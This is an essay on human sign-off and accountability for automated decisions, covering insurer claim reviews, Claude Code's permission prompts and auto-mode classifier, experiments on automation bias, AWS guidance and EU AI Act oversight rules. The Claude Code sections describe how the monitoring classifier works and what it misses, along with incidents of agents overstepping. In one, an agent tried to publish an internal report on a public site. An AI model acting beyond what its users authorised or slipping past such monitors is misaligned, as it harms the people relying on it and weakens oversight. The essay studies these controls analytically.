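Neither law stops an insurer from approving claims automatically, so Cigna could go on paying 94% of PxDx claims without a doctor's involvement. The two sides disagree only about the other 6%. If a doctor has to read each of those files, many of the claims will cost more to refuse than to pay, and an insurer that watches its costs will probably pay them, as Cigna did before PxDx. The California judge also expected insurers to pay more claims because the state requires a clinician's review. Patients would face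 fewer unexpected bills, but employers and policyholders would pay for the additional claims, including some for tests that didn't help anyone.

Individual review does not guarantee a better decision, though. The second Cigna doctor reviewed van Terheyden's case and still refused to pay, because the patient had no earlier record of the deficiency the test was meant to find. Correcting that reasoning in Cigna's coverage rules would have helped every patient in the same position, not just one at a time as more careful individual review could have.

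## Developers who approve a coding agent's actions

Doctors at Cigna signed denials in batches because their workload left no time to read the files. Software developers who use AI coding agents also approve almost every request, but they set their own pace and can turn the requests off. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic published data on how developers use that freedom. It also announced that an automated check would replace most approvals by default in Claude Code, its coding agent.

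### How the agent asks

A coding agent is an AI system that completes programming tasks by editing files and running commands on a developer's computer. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent can read project files freely but needs the developer's approval for most actions that edit a file, run a command or reach the network, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*. Developers can also write rules that approve some commands in advance, or bypass the permission checks, which Anthropic recommends only on isolated machines.

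Auto mode gives most of this work to a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that only read or search go ahead unchecked, as do edits inside the project folder, which developers can review later. Almost everything else goes to the classifier. It makes a quick decision, erring on the side of blocking, and then takes a slower look at anything it was about to block.

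The classifier has to decide whether the developer authorised an action. It receives the developer's messages and the agent's proposed commands but not the agent's commentary, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. If a developer asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (abandoned lines of work) and the agent tries to delete them from a shared server, the classifier should block the deletion, because the developer may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

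When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer. Developers therefore still receive escalated decisions in auto mode, but far fewer.

When auto mode was optional, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. The current edition of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists it as the starting mode for all interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

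### Why developers stopped reading

Users approved 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had reported 93% in March. Most commands are safe, so neither figure proves that people were careless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%.

The settings people chose are better evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or told Claude Code to stop asking about a command. In June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some commands in advance. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules covering languages such as Python. Those language rules have nearly the same effect as allowing any command, because a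 Python program can do almost anything its user can.

Inconvenience alone could explain much of this. Suppose a developer gets 200 requests a day, spends 15 seconds reading each one, and one command in 2,000 is dangerous. Reading the requests takes 50 minutes a day, and a dangerous command comes up about once every ten days, so the developer spends more than eight hours reading for each dangerous command.

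A wish to escape blame is a poor explanation for why developers bypass the checks. A developer who bypasses them has no human or machine reviewer to blame, and the command includes the words "dangerously skip permissions". A developer who wanted to avoid blame would do better to use auto mode and say that the classifier had allowed the action. Many of these developers probably faced little blame anyway, since a mistake in a personal project mostly harms the person who made it.

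Growing trust in the agent may also have contributed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Their most common reason was to correct it or supply missing technical context.

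Many experienced users therefore seem to supervise the agent instead of approving its actions. But Anthropic acknowledges that they may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. People who distrust the agent are more likely to stop using it, so those who reached 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

### One dangerous command among many

To find out what reviewers miss, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a custom test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring.

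The testers rejected the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published totals also reveal how often the two agreed:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding a human reviewer to the classifier would have stopped only six more commands. The testers rejected about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, where a second opinion would have helped. They might have done better if they had seen only these few commands.

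Approval fatigue played some part. The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. People who clicked through requests quickly may have been more likely to reach 50, which could explain some of the drop.

But fatigue cannot be the main reason the testers did so badly, because more than four in five approved the dangerous command even when they were fresh. If all of them had stopped commands at the early rate of 17%, they would have stopped about 179 instead of 143.

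Some testers may not have understood the command, and others may have assumed, correctly, that it could do no harm in a test environment. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had no files to lose and no colleagues who would ask why they had approved it. In the earlier model, a reviewer in this position approves requests without reading them.

The study therefore cannot show how carefully an engineer reads a command that could delete their employer's customer records. Engineers would presumably catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands if the stakes were real, but they would have to catch more than six times that share to match the classifier. Experiments that make reviewers answer for their decisions give better evidence of how much accountability helps.

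### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. An AI model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A grade of 7 or more counted as serious harm, which included deleting rows from a production database, the live data that a service depends on. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

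Users chose their own mode, so this was not a randomised test. In March, Anthropic had warned that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Developers who took that advice would have used manual approval for the work where a mistake could do the most damage. Anthropic also says auto mode runs only on newer models, so the manual sessions may have included older models that made more mistakes.

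The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flagged. If it flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto sessions, and ten of the flagged sessions in each mode caused serious harm, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the harm was equal. These numbers are invented, and there is no sign that this happened, but a comparison limited to flagged sessions cannot rule it out.

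The comparison does have an advantage over the tester study, because these people were doing their own work. The gap also appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested. The two studies have different weaknesses and point in the same direction, so auto mode is fairly likely to be at least as safe as the way most people click through requests.

Auto mode may not be safer than careful review. Anthropic tested its original classifier on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than an employee wanted, and it missed 17% of them (about nine). The company said that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who had been carefully approving every action. Some of the 52 actions were in the test because an employee had refused them, so people do sometimes catch these mistakes while working.

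Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. A coding agent is more useful if it can run for hours without stopping, and the company says that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). Those customers chose to adopt it, so some of the difference may have other causes. But Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which would make little sense if people always missed 86% of the danger.

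Willison (2026), a programmer outside the company, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, so that a wrong decision by a person or a classifier matters less.

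### Asking about the plan instead

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and users rejected 39% of those plans, compared with 3% of requests to approve an action. This suggests that people consider a decision carefully when it is big enough to be worth their time.

The two rates measure different things, though. Users reject a plan by choosing "No, keep planning", which lets them tell the agent what to change, according to Anthropic. A rejected plan may therefore be a sensible draft that needed another feature. Developers know what they want to build, so they can judge a plan without understanding every command it will involve. That fits how people already divide the work with the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in a typical session, people make most of the decisions about what to do and leave Claude most of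 the decisions about how to do it.

Still, when people reject or revise a decision 39% of the time, their answer often changes what happens. This is a reason to escalate fewer and larger decisions, as some companies already do. Engineers at Adobe and at the autonomous driving company Nuro receive finished pull requests to review, and some of Nuro's agents work overnight and deliver theirs by morning.

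Developers who review only a coding agent's plan or its finished change can miss what it does in between. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and a classifier blocked the attempt. A developer could not have foreseen this from the plan and would have found out too late from the finished work. If people stop approving small actions, something else has to control those actions, whether a classifier or limits on what the agent can reach.

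Another option is to escalate only actions that nobody can undo. In the February data, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the developer with 200 requests a day would get one or two. The number would probably be higher in practice, because the 0.8% is a share of all actions, including harmless ones that never need permission. But even ten requests a day would leave time to read each one properly.

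Fewer requests can also cause a problem, because a person who has not been following the work may be slow to understand it. Htin argues in the JOLT Digest that the law cannot make people step in at the moment a system fails, because that is when they are least engaged. A developer whom Claude Code calls back after 20 blocked actions might face this problem but, unlike a pilot, can usually take ten minutes to read what happened.

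Larger reviews can also become routine. If auto mode does produce 25% more pull requests, a reviewer who used to read 20 a week would have 25. Some developers don't want to approve plans either. Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, describes giving up plan mode in June and moving everything to auto mode.

### Amazon's criticism of constant approval

Amazon's cloud computing arm, AWS, which sells tools for running AI agents, also argues against asking people to approve everything. Its *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* warns that too many requests make approval "reflexive rather than deliberate" and shift liability to people "placed in a position to fail". The point about liability is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, though it comes from a company that builds such systems. AWS would keep human decisions for actions with serious consequences, such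 as changing valuable production data, starting a financial transaction or sending sensitive information outside the company.

AWS's more detailed guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, also recommends showing reviewers the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences, because a reviewer who sees only the proposed action can do little more than a token review. If nobody responds in time, the system should normally block the action. The company should record who decided and when.

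The guidance conflicts with the criticism in one respect, because its baseline still calls for one reviewer to approve low-risk changes. For a coding agent, that could bring back many of the requests that wear people out. AWS allows reviewers to approve a narrow type of action in advance, but it rejects blanket approvals, which would include the Python rules that many Claude Code users had written.

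AWS wants fixed rules to decide which actions are risky enough for human review, with a language model's opinion only as an additional input, so Amazon's criticism is not an endorsement of Claude Code's auto mode either. If a model reads the same untrusted material as the agent, the same malicious text could mislead both. Anthropic reduces this risk by not showing its classifier the files and web pages that the agent reads, but a model still makes the decision.

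AWS also proposes that agents earn more autonomy. A company would record the agent's recommendations, the reviewer's decisions and the outcomes, then relax the approval requirement for a type of task once the record was good enough. But careless approvals would be recorded as agreement with the agent, as would have happened with the 910 of 1,053 testers who approved a dangerous command in Anthropic's study. The recorded outcomes should eventually correct this, but the company may relax the rules before a rare disaster appears in the record. Planting a few fake dangerous requests, as the study did, would be a quicker way to find out whether reviewers check what they approve.

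Amazon introduced extra reviews by senior engineers after its shopping site had outages in early 2026. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, the company said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI agent took from an outdated internal wiki.

The extra reviews conflict less with Amazon's criticism than they seem to, because Amazon objects to approving every small action, and a senior engineer reviewing a finished change makes one large decision. But the reviews will help only if those engineers have time for them. Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, a critical commentary, argues that peer review depends on the people Amazon has been laying off by the thousands.

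### Who answers when the classifier is wrong

A developer who approves a dangerous command has at least signed off on it. In auto mode, nobody signs off on individual actions because the developer has delegated those decisions. Vonk wrote that when auto mode was optional, "if it went wrong that was on me". Vonk sees auto mode differently now that it is the default, because it also applies to people who never thought about the choice.

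The classifier's mistakes make the question harder. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a developer might say "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier might take this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. The developer could fairly say they never approved that, but their employer could reply that the developer gave a vague instruction to a powerful tool.

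Amazon's security executive Eric Brandwine would hold the developer responsible. In *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026), he says of an outage caused by an agent's script, "that's still my responsibility". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the logs record which person it acted for. This keeps a person accountable without requiring them to approve every action, and it is more honest than having someone approve actions without reading them. Hembree notes that removing human checkpoints would help Amazon sell more AI services.

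In October, Amazon revised its guideline for software engineers to emphasise that the outcome matters most, not which tools they use, according to *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026). If managers apply this to failures as well as successes, engineers could not excuse a failure by pointing to their use of an AI. This is a form of outcome accountability, which can be hard on someone who gave clear instructions if the classifier failed. Last Week in AWS accuses Amazon of having already sacrificed its engineers' reputations to protect an AI tool.

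State law has begun to address the question too. The law firm Baker Botts says that California's AB 316 recognizes that AI systems make decisions and ensures accountability for them, while a Texas law that took effect on the same day focuses on intentional misconduct. A developer who simply left the default on would seem to face less legal risk under the Texas law.

A fairer arrangement might divide responsibility by what each party controls. The developer would answer for the instructions and access they gave the agent, the employer for allowing auto mode on systems where a mistake could be serious, and Anthropic for how often its classifier fails. Anthropic warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", but this warning does not settle who should bear the risk.

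Auto mode may also give developers an excuse that they did not have when they bypassed the checks. It is still unknown whether they want one, because the data don't distinguish people who switched to auto mode for convenience from people who switched to avoid blame. A study could separate the two groups by varying whether a company's incident reports name the developer or only the agent, while keeping the number of permission requests the same. Developers who wanted to avoid blame would use auto mode more when the reports named only the agent, while those who wanted convenience would use it equally often under both policies.

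## Experiments that change what the reviewer answers for

Anthropic's data cannot show whether developers would read more carefully if they had to answer for what they approved, because nobody varied whether they had to. Psychologists have varied accountability in experiments since the 1980s, mostly with no machine involved. Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999) and concluded that accountability tends to improve people's thinking when they know, before deciding, that they will have to explain their reasoning to an audience whose views they do not know.

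Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. He added that accountability can do so only if people respect the audience and do not feel pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

The audience's views matter because thinking takes effort, and someone who knows what the boss believes can avoid that effort by agreeing. Someone who doesn't know has to imagine what a critic might say, and may notice a weakness in their own reasoning. After people have made a decision, though, the easiest course is to defend it.

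An approver often has a good idea of what the people they answer to think. The employer chose the AI system and presumably expects it to be right most of the time, so agreeing with it looks like the acceptable answer. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) observed a similar effect in a simulated meeting about advertising copy, where accountability sometimes led advertising professionals to emphasise what their audience would find acceptable instead of the most accurate information.

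Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, list both good and bad effects of accountability. In some experiments, accountable people judged probabilities better and took more notice of evidence against their own views. In others, they stuck with failing projects, avoided risk or let nearly irrelevant details distract them. Hall (2015) also cites research that linked accountability to more age stereotyping.

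### Judging the method or the result

Suppose a bank employee signs off on a loan that an AI system has recommended, and the borrower stops paying. Under process accountability, the manager asks what the employee checked before signing, while under outcome accountability, the manager looks only at the unpaid loan.

A single outcome is weak evidence of how carefully someone worked. In the earlier model, the error rate was 2% after a proper review and 4% without one. If 1,000 employees each review a loan properly and another 1,000 sign one unread, 20 of the careful employees and 40 of the careless ones will approve a bad loan. A bank that judged them by outcomes would blame 60 people, a third of whom had done their job, and would overlook 960 who had not.

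Process accountability can reach those 960. Suppose the bank examines one approval in 20 and can always tell whether the employee read the file. If reading takes 10 units of effort, as in the same model, a penalty of just over 200 units for signing without reading would make reading worthwhile. If the bank could tell only half the time, the penalty would have to be just over 400.

Tetlock and Mellers, writing about intelligence analysts, warn that process accountability can turn into ritual, with people putting their effort into convincing superiors of their rigour. An approver could fill in every box on a checklist without thinking about the case. Outcome accountability leaves people free to find better methods but tempts them to manipulate the results. Managers at the food company Heinz, who earned bonuses only if profits rose each year, changed the timing of shipments and paid in advance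 for services to keep the figures rising. The chapter *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments that emphasise the benefits of process accountability and points out blind spots in that research.

Accountability can also change which mistakes people make without making them better at the task. Tetlock and Mellers imagine three forecasters who are equally good at telling which countries are developing nuclear weapons. The one most afraid of missing a weapons programme will raise the most false alarms. Judges who detain more high-risk defendants before an election may likewise have lowered their threshold for detention. An experiment therefore has to count both misses and false alarms to show that accountability improved judgement.

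### Students and pilots in simulated cockpits

Early research on automation bias focused on aviation. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested 80 students on a simulated flying task with 100 events to respond to, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had a computerised aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and other instruments were always right.

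The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it, who had to watch the gauges themselves. The aid also gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted, and students followed 3.92 of them on average. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

These students underrated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. It raised the average number of correct responses from about 84 to 89, so relying on it was mostly sensible. But the students failed to notice when the aid was wrong, although the evidence was on the same screen.

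Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then used a flight simulation to test whether accountability would reduce these errors. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports that automation bias fell when participants had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Other kinds of accountability did not have this effect. People seem to put their effort into whatever they expect to be questioned about, so questioning reviewers mainly about their speed, as Cigna's managers did, would be a mistake.

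Professional pilots responded differently. In Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' *Automation Bias*, holding pilots accountable in a simulator did not significantly change their performance. Perhaps they already felt answerable for their flying, so the experimenter could add little to that feeling. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify that it was working correctly. But conscientious people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, so this does not show that feeling accountable caused the checking.

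These experiments are more than 20 years old and used much simpler machines than today's. Wilkins points out in a thesis that most accountability research has studied people dealing with other people, and that it is unclear how far the findings apply to current automation. The cockpit task also gave people a perfect instrument for catching the machine's mistakes, whereas someone reviewing a language model's legal summary has none and may have to read the original documents.

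### Telling people that they are responsible

Kupfer and colleagues extended the question to AI by asking people to choose job applicants using a dashboard of AI recommendations. They gave some participants only general information about the system, warned others that it could make errors, and told another group that they were responsible for the decision.

The warning about errors led people to check more, but the reminder of responsibility did not, which surprised the researchers. Across the experiment, people who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, though this could partly be because they were more diligent to begin with.

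The result is consistent with the flight simulations, because telling people that they are responsible is different from telling them that somebody will ask about their decision. Many sign-off forms include a line like "I take responsibility for this decision", and the experiment suggests that this does little to make people check. A list of the system's known mistakes might do more, because it tells reviewers what to look for.

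People also leave AI mistakes uncorrected for reasons unrelated to escaping blame. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes if a correction took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI.

Having something at stake may reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that resembled their own work, whereas many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. The survey suggests that a lack of incentive caused much of the bias. But experts also know more about the task, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of motivation from that of knowledge.

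### Managers who could avoid an explanation

In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch (2023) tested whether managers would accept bad advice to avoid explaining themselves. Their 143 participants, from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, forecast a year's sales of walking aids. An adviser, either a human marketing expert or an AI, supplied a forecast that the manager could adjust. The researchers deliberately produced this forecast with a poor method that lagged behind the growth in sales.

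A manager whose forecast missed by more than 10% would have to write an explanation of at least 200 characters, and the company's board would question their competence. Some managers had a way out of writing it. If they left the adviser's forecast unchanged, they would not have to explain anything, however wrong it turned out to be. The table shows how much managers changed the forecast on average:

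| Adviser | No way to avoid an explanation | No explanation if they left the forecast unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing expert | 5.05% | 2.76% |
| AI | 5.18% | 5.99% |

Managers with the way out relied more on the human expert. They made smaller corrections to the expert's forecast, and their average error rose from 17.0% to 18.4%. With the AI, the way out did not reduce corrections, and the error stayed at 17.0%. Aschauer and colleagues argue that managers expect their superiors to accept a human scapegoat more readily than an AI. They reject the explanation that managers merely wanted to avoid typing, because accepting the AI's forecast would have saved them the same typing.

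The evidence is fairly weak. Only 23 managers had both a human adviser and a way out, and the difference between the advisers fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). The researchers also excluded 82 people who failed comprehension questions. If the researchers originally offered the way out to half of the managers, the exclusions removed about half of that group but less than a quarter of the other, so the two groups that remained may have differed in more than what they had to explain.

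The result may also depend on what the AI is like. Managers who felt comfortable interacting with such systems changed the AI's forecast by 4.48% when they had a way out, compared with 6.85% for those who did not. This difference was not quite significant either, and the managers only read a description of the AI. But if people find it easier to blame a system they can talk to, managers could shift more blame onto a modern chatbot than onto the AI in this study.

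Two older findings that Aschauer and colleagues cite are closer to the claim about sign-off. Stout and others (2014) found that people who expected to have to justify their travel arrangements preferred to delegate them to a software agent. This directly supports the idea that having to answer for a decision can make people hand it to a machine, at least when the rules allow it and the decision is minor. Fildes and Goodwin (2007) found that forecasters made fewer and smaller adjustments to a recommended forecast when they had to explain each one in writing.

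Many organisations have a similar rule, which requires reasons for an override but not for an approval. This discourages overrides mainly in routine cases, where nobody expects much blame for an error. Suppose, for example, that writing an explanation is as unpleasant for the reviewer as 30 units of blame, and that an error brings 50 units whether or not the reviewer followed the machine. The reviewer will then override the machine only if they are more than 80% sure that it is wrong. If an error brings 1,000 units, being 51.5% sure is enough.

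Fewer overrides can mean better decisions, since most bail judges made worse decisions when they overrode the algorithm. But a rule that makes it easier to agree with the algorithm does so even when the algorithm is wrong.

### A house for sale and a house on a loan form

In Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla's *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (2023), greater accountability had the opposite effect on how much people relied on a machine. The researchers were interested in managers, but their participants were 410 American online workers who estimated the value of a house they imagined owning. Some had to decide whether to sell it, which the paper calls an operating decision. Others had to report its value on a business loan application, a reporting decision because an outsider will examine the figure. Participants felt somewhat more pressure to justify their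 use of advice in the reporting task, at 3.82 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.44 in the operating task.

After making an estimate, each participant received a figure 6% lower, from either an online valuation algorithm or an estate agent, and could revise their estimate. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). When participants did not know how accurate the algorithm was, the average was 0.53 for selling and 0.72 for the loan application. At those averages, someone who had valued the house at $300,000 would have lowered their estimate to about $290,500 for selling and $287,000 for the loan application.

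The loan application seems to have increased reliance on the algorithm but not on the estate agent. Reliance on the agent, worked back from the published averages, was about 0.57 for selling and 0.58 for the loan. If borrowers had chosen lower figures simply to avoid trouble with the lender, reliance on the agent should have risen too.

Aghazadeh and colleagues had not predicted this, so they ran another experiment with 101 people to explain it. When the instructions asked for an objective estimate, 54% chose the algorithm as their adviser, compared with 37% when they asked for an accurate one. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but participants also thought the agent was more prone to bias and the algorithm more prone to error. A borrower may therefore rely on an algorithm because it looks neutral to a loan officer, even if the borrower doesn't think it is more accurate.

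Telling participants that 90% of the algorithm's valuations were accurate removed most of the effect. Its influence was then 0.65 for selling and 0.70 for the loan. The same information about the estate agent raised reliance on the agent in the loan task from 0.58 to 0.79. The researchers think that accountable people pay more attention to the 10% of cases in which an algorithm fails.

The managers and the homeowners may both have chosen advice that would be easy to defend, since the managers could blame a respected colleague and the homeowners could cite a calculation that nobody could call self-serving. Neither experiment let people delegate the decision, so both concern deference to advice.

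### A drone with one button left

Software that supports an overseer can recommend an action, warn of a problem or block dangerous options. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested blocking in *Don't blame me*. They asked 274 people to watch ten flights by an autonomous delivery drone. During each flight the drone ran into a problem, such as bad weather, and handed over control. The participant then had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all.

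An AI greyed out actions it classified as unsafe, which left some participants with six options and others with four, two or one. The right action was always available except in the last flight, where every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced at least one failure before rating how responsible they felt.

Participants with one option felt less responsible than the others. They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and understood less about it. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six, so people can lose most of their options and still feel responsible if they have some real choice.

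Participants with one option also made the best decisions, unsurprisingly, because the AI had already chosen for them. More surprisingly, those with two options did no better than those with six, even though a random guess would be right half the time with two options and a sixth of the time with six. Safety improved only when the human no longer had a useful choice, and Faas and colleagues question whether the law should require human oversight then.

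A plain approve-or-block sign-off closely resembles the version with one option. Participants in that version refused only 22 times in about 700 decisions. They were usually right not to refuse, but the ratings suggest that people who sign off this way may feel little responsibility for the result. Other people might still blame them, as in a moral crumple zone, because the record would show who signed off.

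Designers could restore the feeling of responsibility by adding a second option that is never useful, but Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices. In their results, participants with two, four or six options felt more responsible but made worse decisions. An employer who asked reviewers how responsible they felt would therefore learn little about whether they could catch a mistake.

It is unclear whether participants passed the responsibility to the AI. According to the abstract, their views of the AI's responsibility did not change, but the results section reports a significant difference between participants with one option and those with six. Their views of the developer's responsibility did not change. The participants were novices in a simulation with no real consequences. The researchers asked all of them to explain each decision, so the experiment cannot show whether being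 asked to explain a decision changes how responsible people feel.

### Teachers who had the right answer in front of them

A reviewer with plenty of choice can still defer. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. A list stated which of the student's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8, while others saw one, so the fair mark was 2. The researchers attributed the 5 either to a colleague or to an AI, and teachers then gave their own mark. The table shows how far the teachers' marks were from the fair one, on average:

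| The proposed 5 was | Fair mark | Colleague's mark | AI's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 points off | 1.58 points off |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 points off | 1.81 points off |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought an AI had given it. The paper's figure of a 22% larger gap is adjusted for differences such as region and subject, while the simple averages differ by about 14%. For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fairly large effect in either direction.

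The AI label mattered less than the influence of the proposed mark itself. That mark was three points off, and teachers who thought a colleague had given it still ended up more than a point off. The AI label raised the remaining error from about 46% of the original to 53%, so replacing the AI with a second teacher would have removed only a small part of the problem. Asking teachers to mark the work before they saw the proposed 5 might have helped more, because they would have had no number to anchor on, although an independent first reading did not help the doctors who judged heart sounds.

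Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers' belief that the AI was competent and responsible for its marks. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI as less competent than a colleague, whether the mark was harsh or lenient. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have been justifying their choice. They were generally unenthusiastic about letting AI grade students, which suggests that people can defer to a machine they would rather not use.

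The experiment did not vary accountability. No student received the marks, and the reward for taking part was a €0.50 donation to charity. In a school, students are more likely to complain about marks that are too low than too high. Fear of complaints might therefore lead teachers to correct the AI's harsh marks and leave the generous ones alone. For bail judges, by contrast, harsh mistakes attract little attention.

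### When reviewers check and when they protect themselves

Accountability led to more checking when people expected questions about their accuracy or overall performance and had a reliable way to find the machine's mistakes. The older research suggests that accountability works best when people know in advance that they will be questioned but don't know which answer the questioner prefers. Stronger accountability does not teach reviewers to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

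People protected themselves when one answer was easier to defend than the other. An answer can be easier to defend because only an override needs an explanation, because the audience is known to favour the machine, or because only one kind of mistake comes to light. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* predicts the same of psychiatrists, who may defer more to an AI's risk score because they worry about defending a decision, although there is little direct evidence from psychiatry.

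Ordinary sign-off tends to encourage self-protection, because the reviewer sees the recommendation first and usually has to explain only a refusal. An organisation could change this by asking reviewers to explain a random sample of their approvals and overrides before anyone knows how those decisions turned out. The person asking should not have seen the machine's recommendation, so that agreeing with it would not count as an explanation. If one decision in 20 led to a five-minute conversation, the reviewer would spend an average of 15 extra seconds per decision. None of these experiments tested this arrangement on professionals using a real AI system, so the case for it rests mainly on research from before such systems existed.

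## Rules on who must answer in the EU and in banking

Lawmakers can make people answer for the individual decisions an AI system escalates, or for the system as a whole. The EU relies heavily on people who can change a decision, while British banking rules make a named executive answer for an entire area of business.

The choice of who must answer matters because people in different jobs can fix different things. In an invented example, a bank's AI system escalates 4,000 proposed loan refusals a month to 20 reviewers, who handle 200 each. After a software update, the system misreads the income of people paid weekly, and 200 of the proposed refusals are wrong.

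| Person | What they see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | About ten of the wrong refusals, one at a time | The decision on each application |
| Executive in charge of lending | Monthly totals, perhaps including overrides | Whether and how the bank uses the system |
| Supplier | Test results and customers' complaints | The software |

If the reviewers catch half of the mistakes, 100 people still miss out on a loan this month, and another 100 next month. A reviewer who sees ten odd cases may not recognise a pattern, and the executive who could switch the system off may never see any of them. A good rule would make someone who can change the system answer for its mistakes, or at least give the reviewer a way to reach that person.

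### What overseers need under the AI Act

The AI Act's oversight rules cover high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. In the example, the supplier is the provider, which develops the system, and the bank is the deployer, which uses it.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the text as amended in July 2026, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

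- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a button or something similar

The power to reverse an output goes further than the power only to approve or block it, because the bank's reviewer could turn a refusal into a loan. The Act is weaker on automation bias, since it requires only that people be able to stay aware of this bias. Awareness may help a little, as a warning about errors did in the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, but reviewers would not learn from a general warning that they should check weekly wages.

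The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose overseers who have the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support. It doesn't specify what these terms require. At the bank, competence presumably includes knowing how to assess income, and authority includes being able to grant a loan that the system would refuse. Support ought to include enough time, but deployers remain free to organise their own staff, and the article sets no limit on caseloads. A regulator would have to argue that a reviewer with 30 seconds per case lacks the necessary support. American laws on insurance denials leave a similar gap.

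Article 26 also requires the deployer to monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think the system threatens people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator. This duty could matter more than the power to override, because once reviewers report a serious fault, the deployer cannot simply let them go on correcting cases one at a time. Banks, however, fulfil the monitoring duty by following the EU's financial rules on internal governance, so its effect on them largely depends on how banking supervisors interpret those rules.

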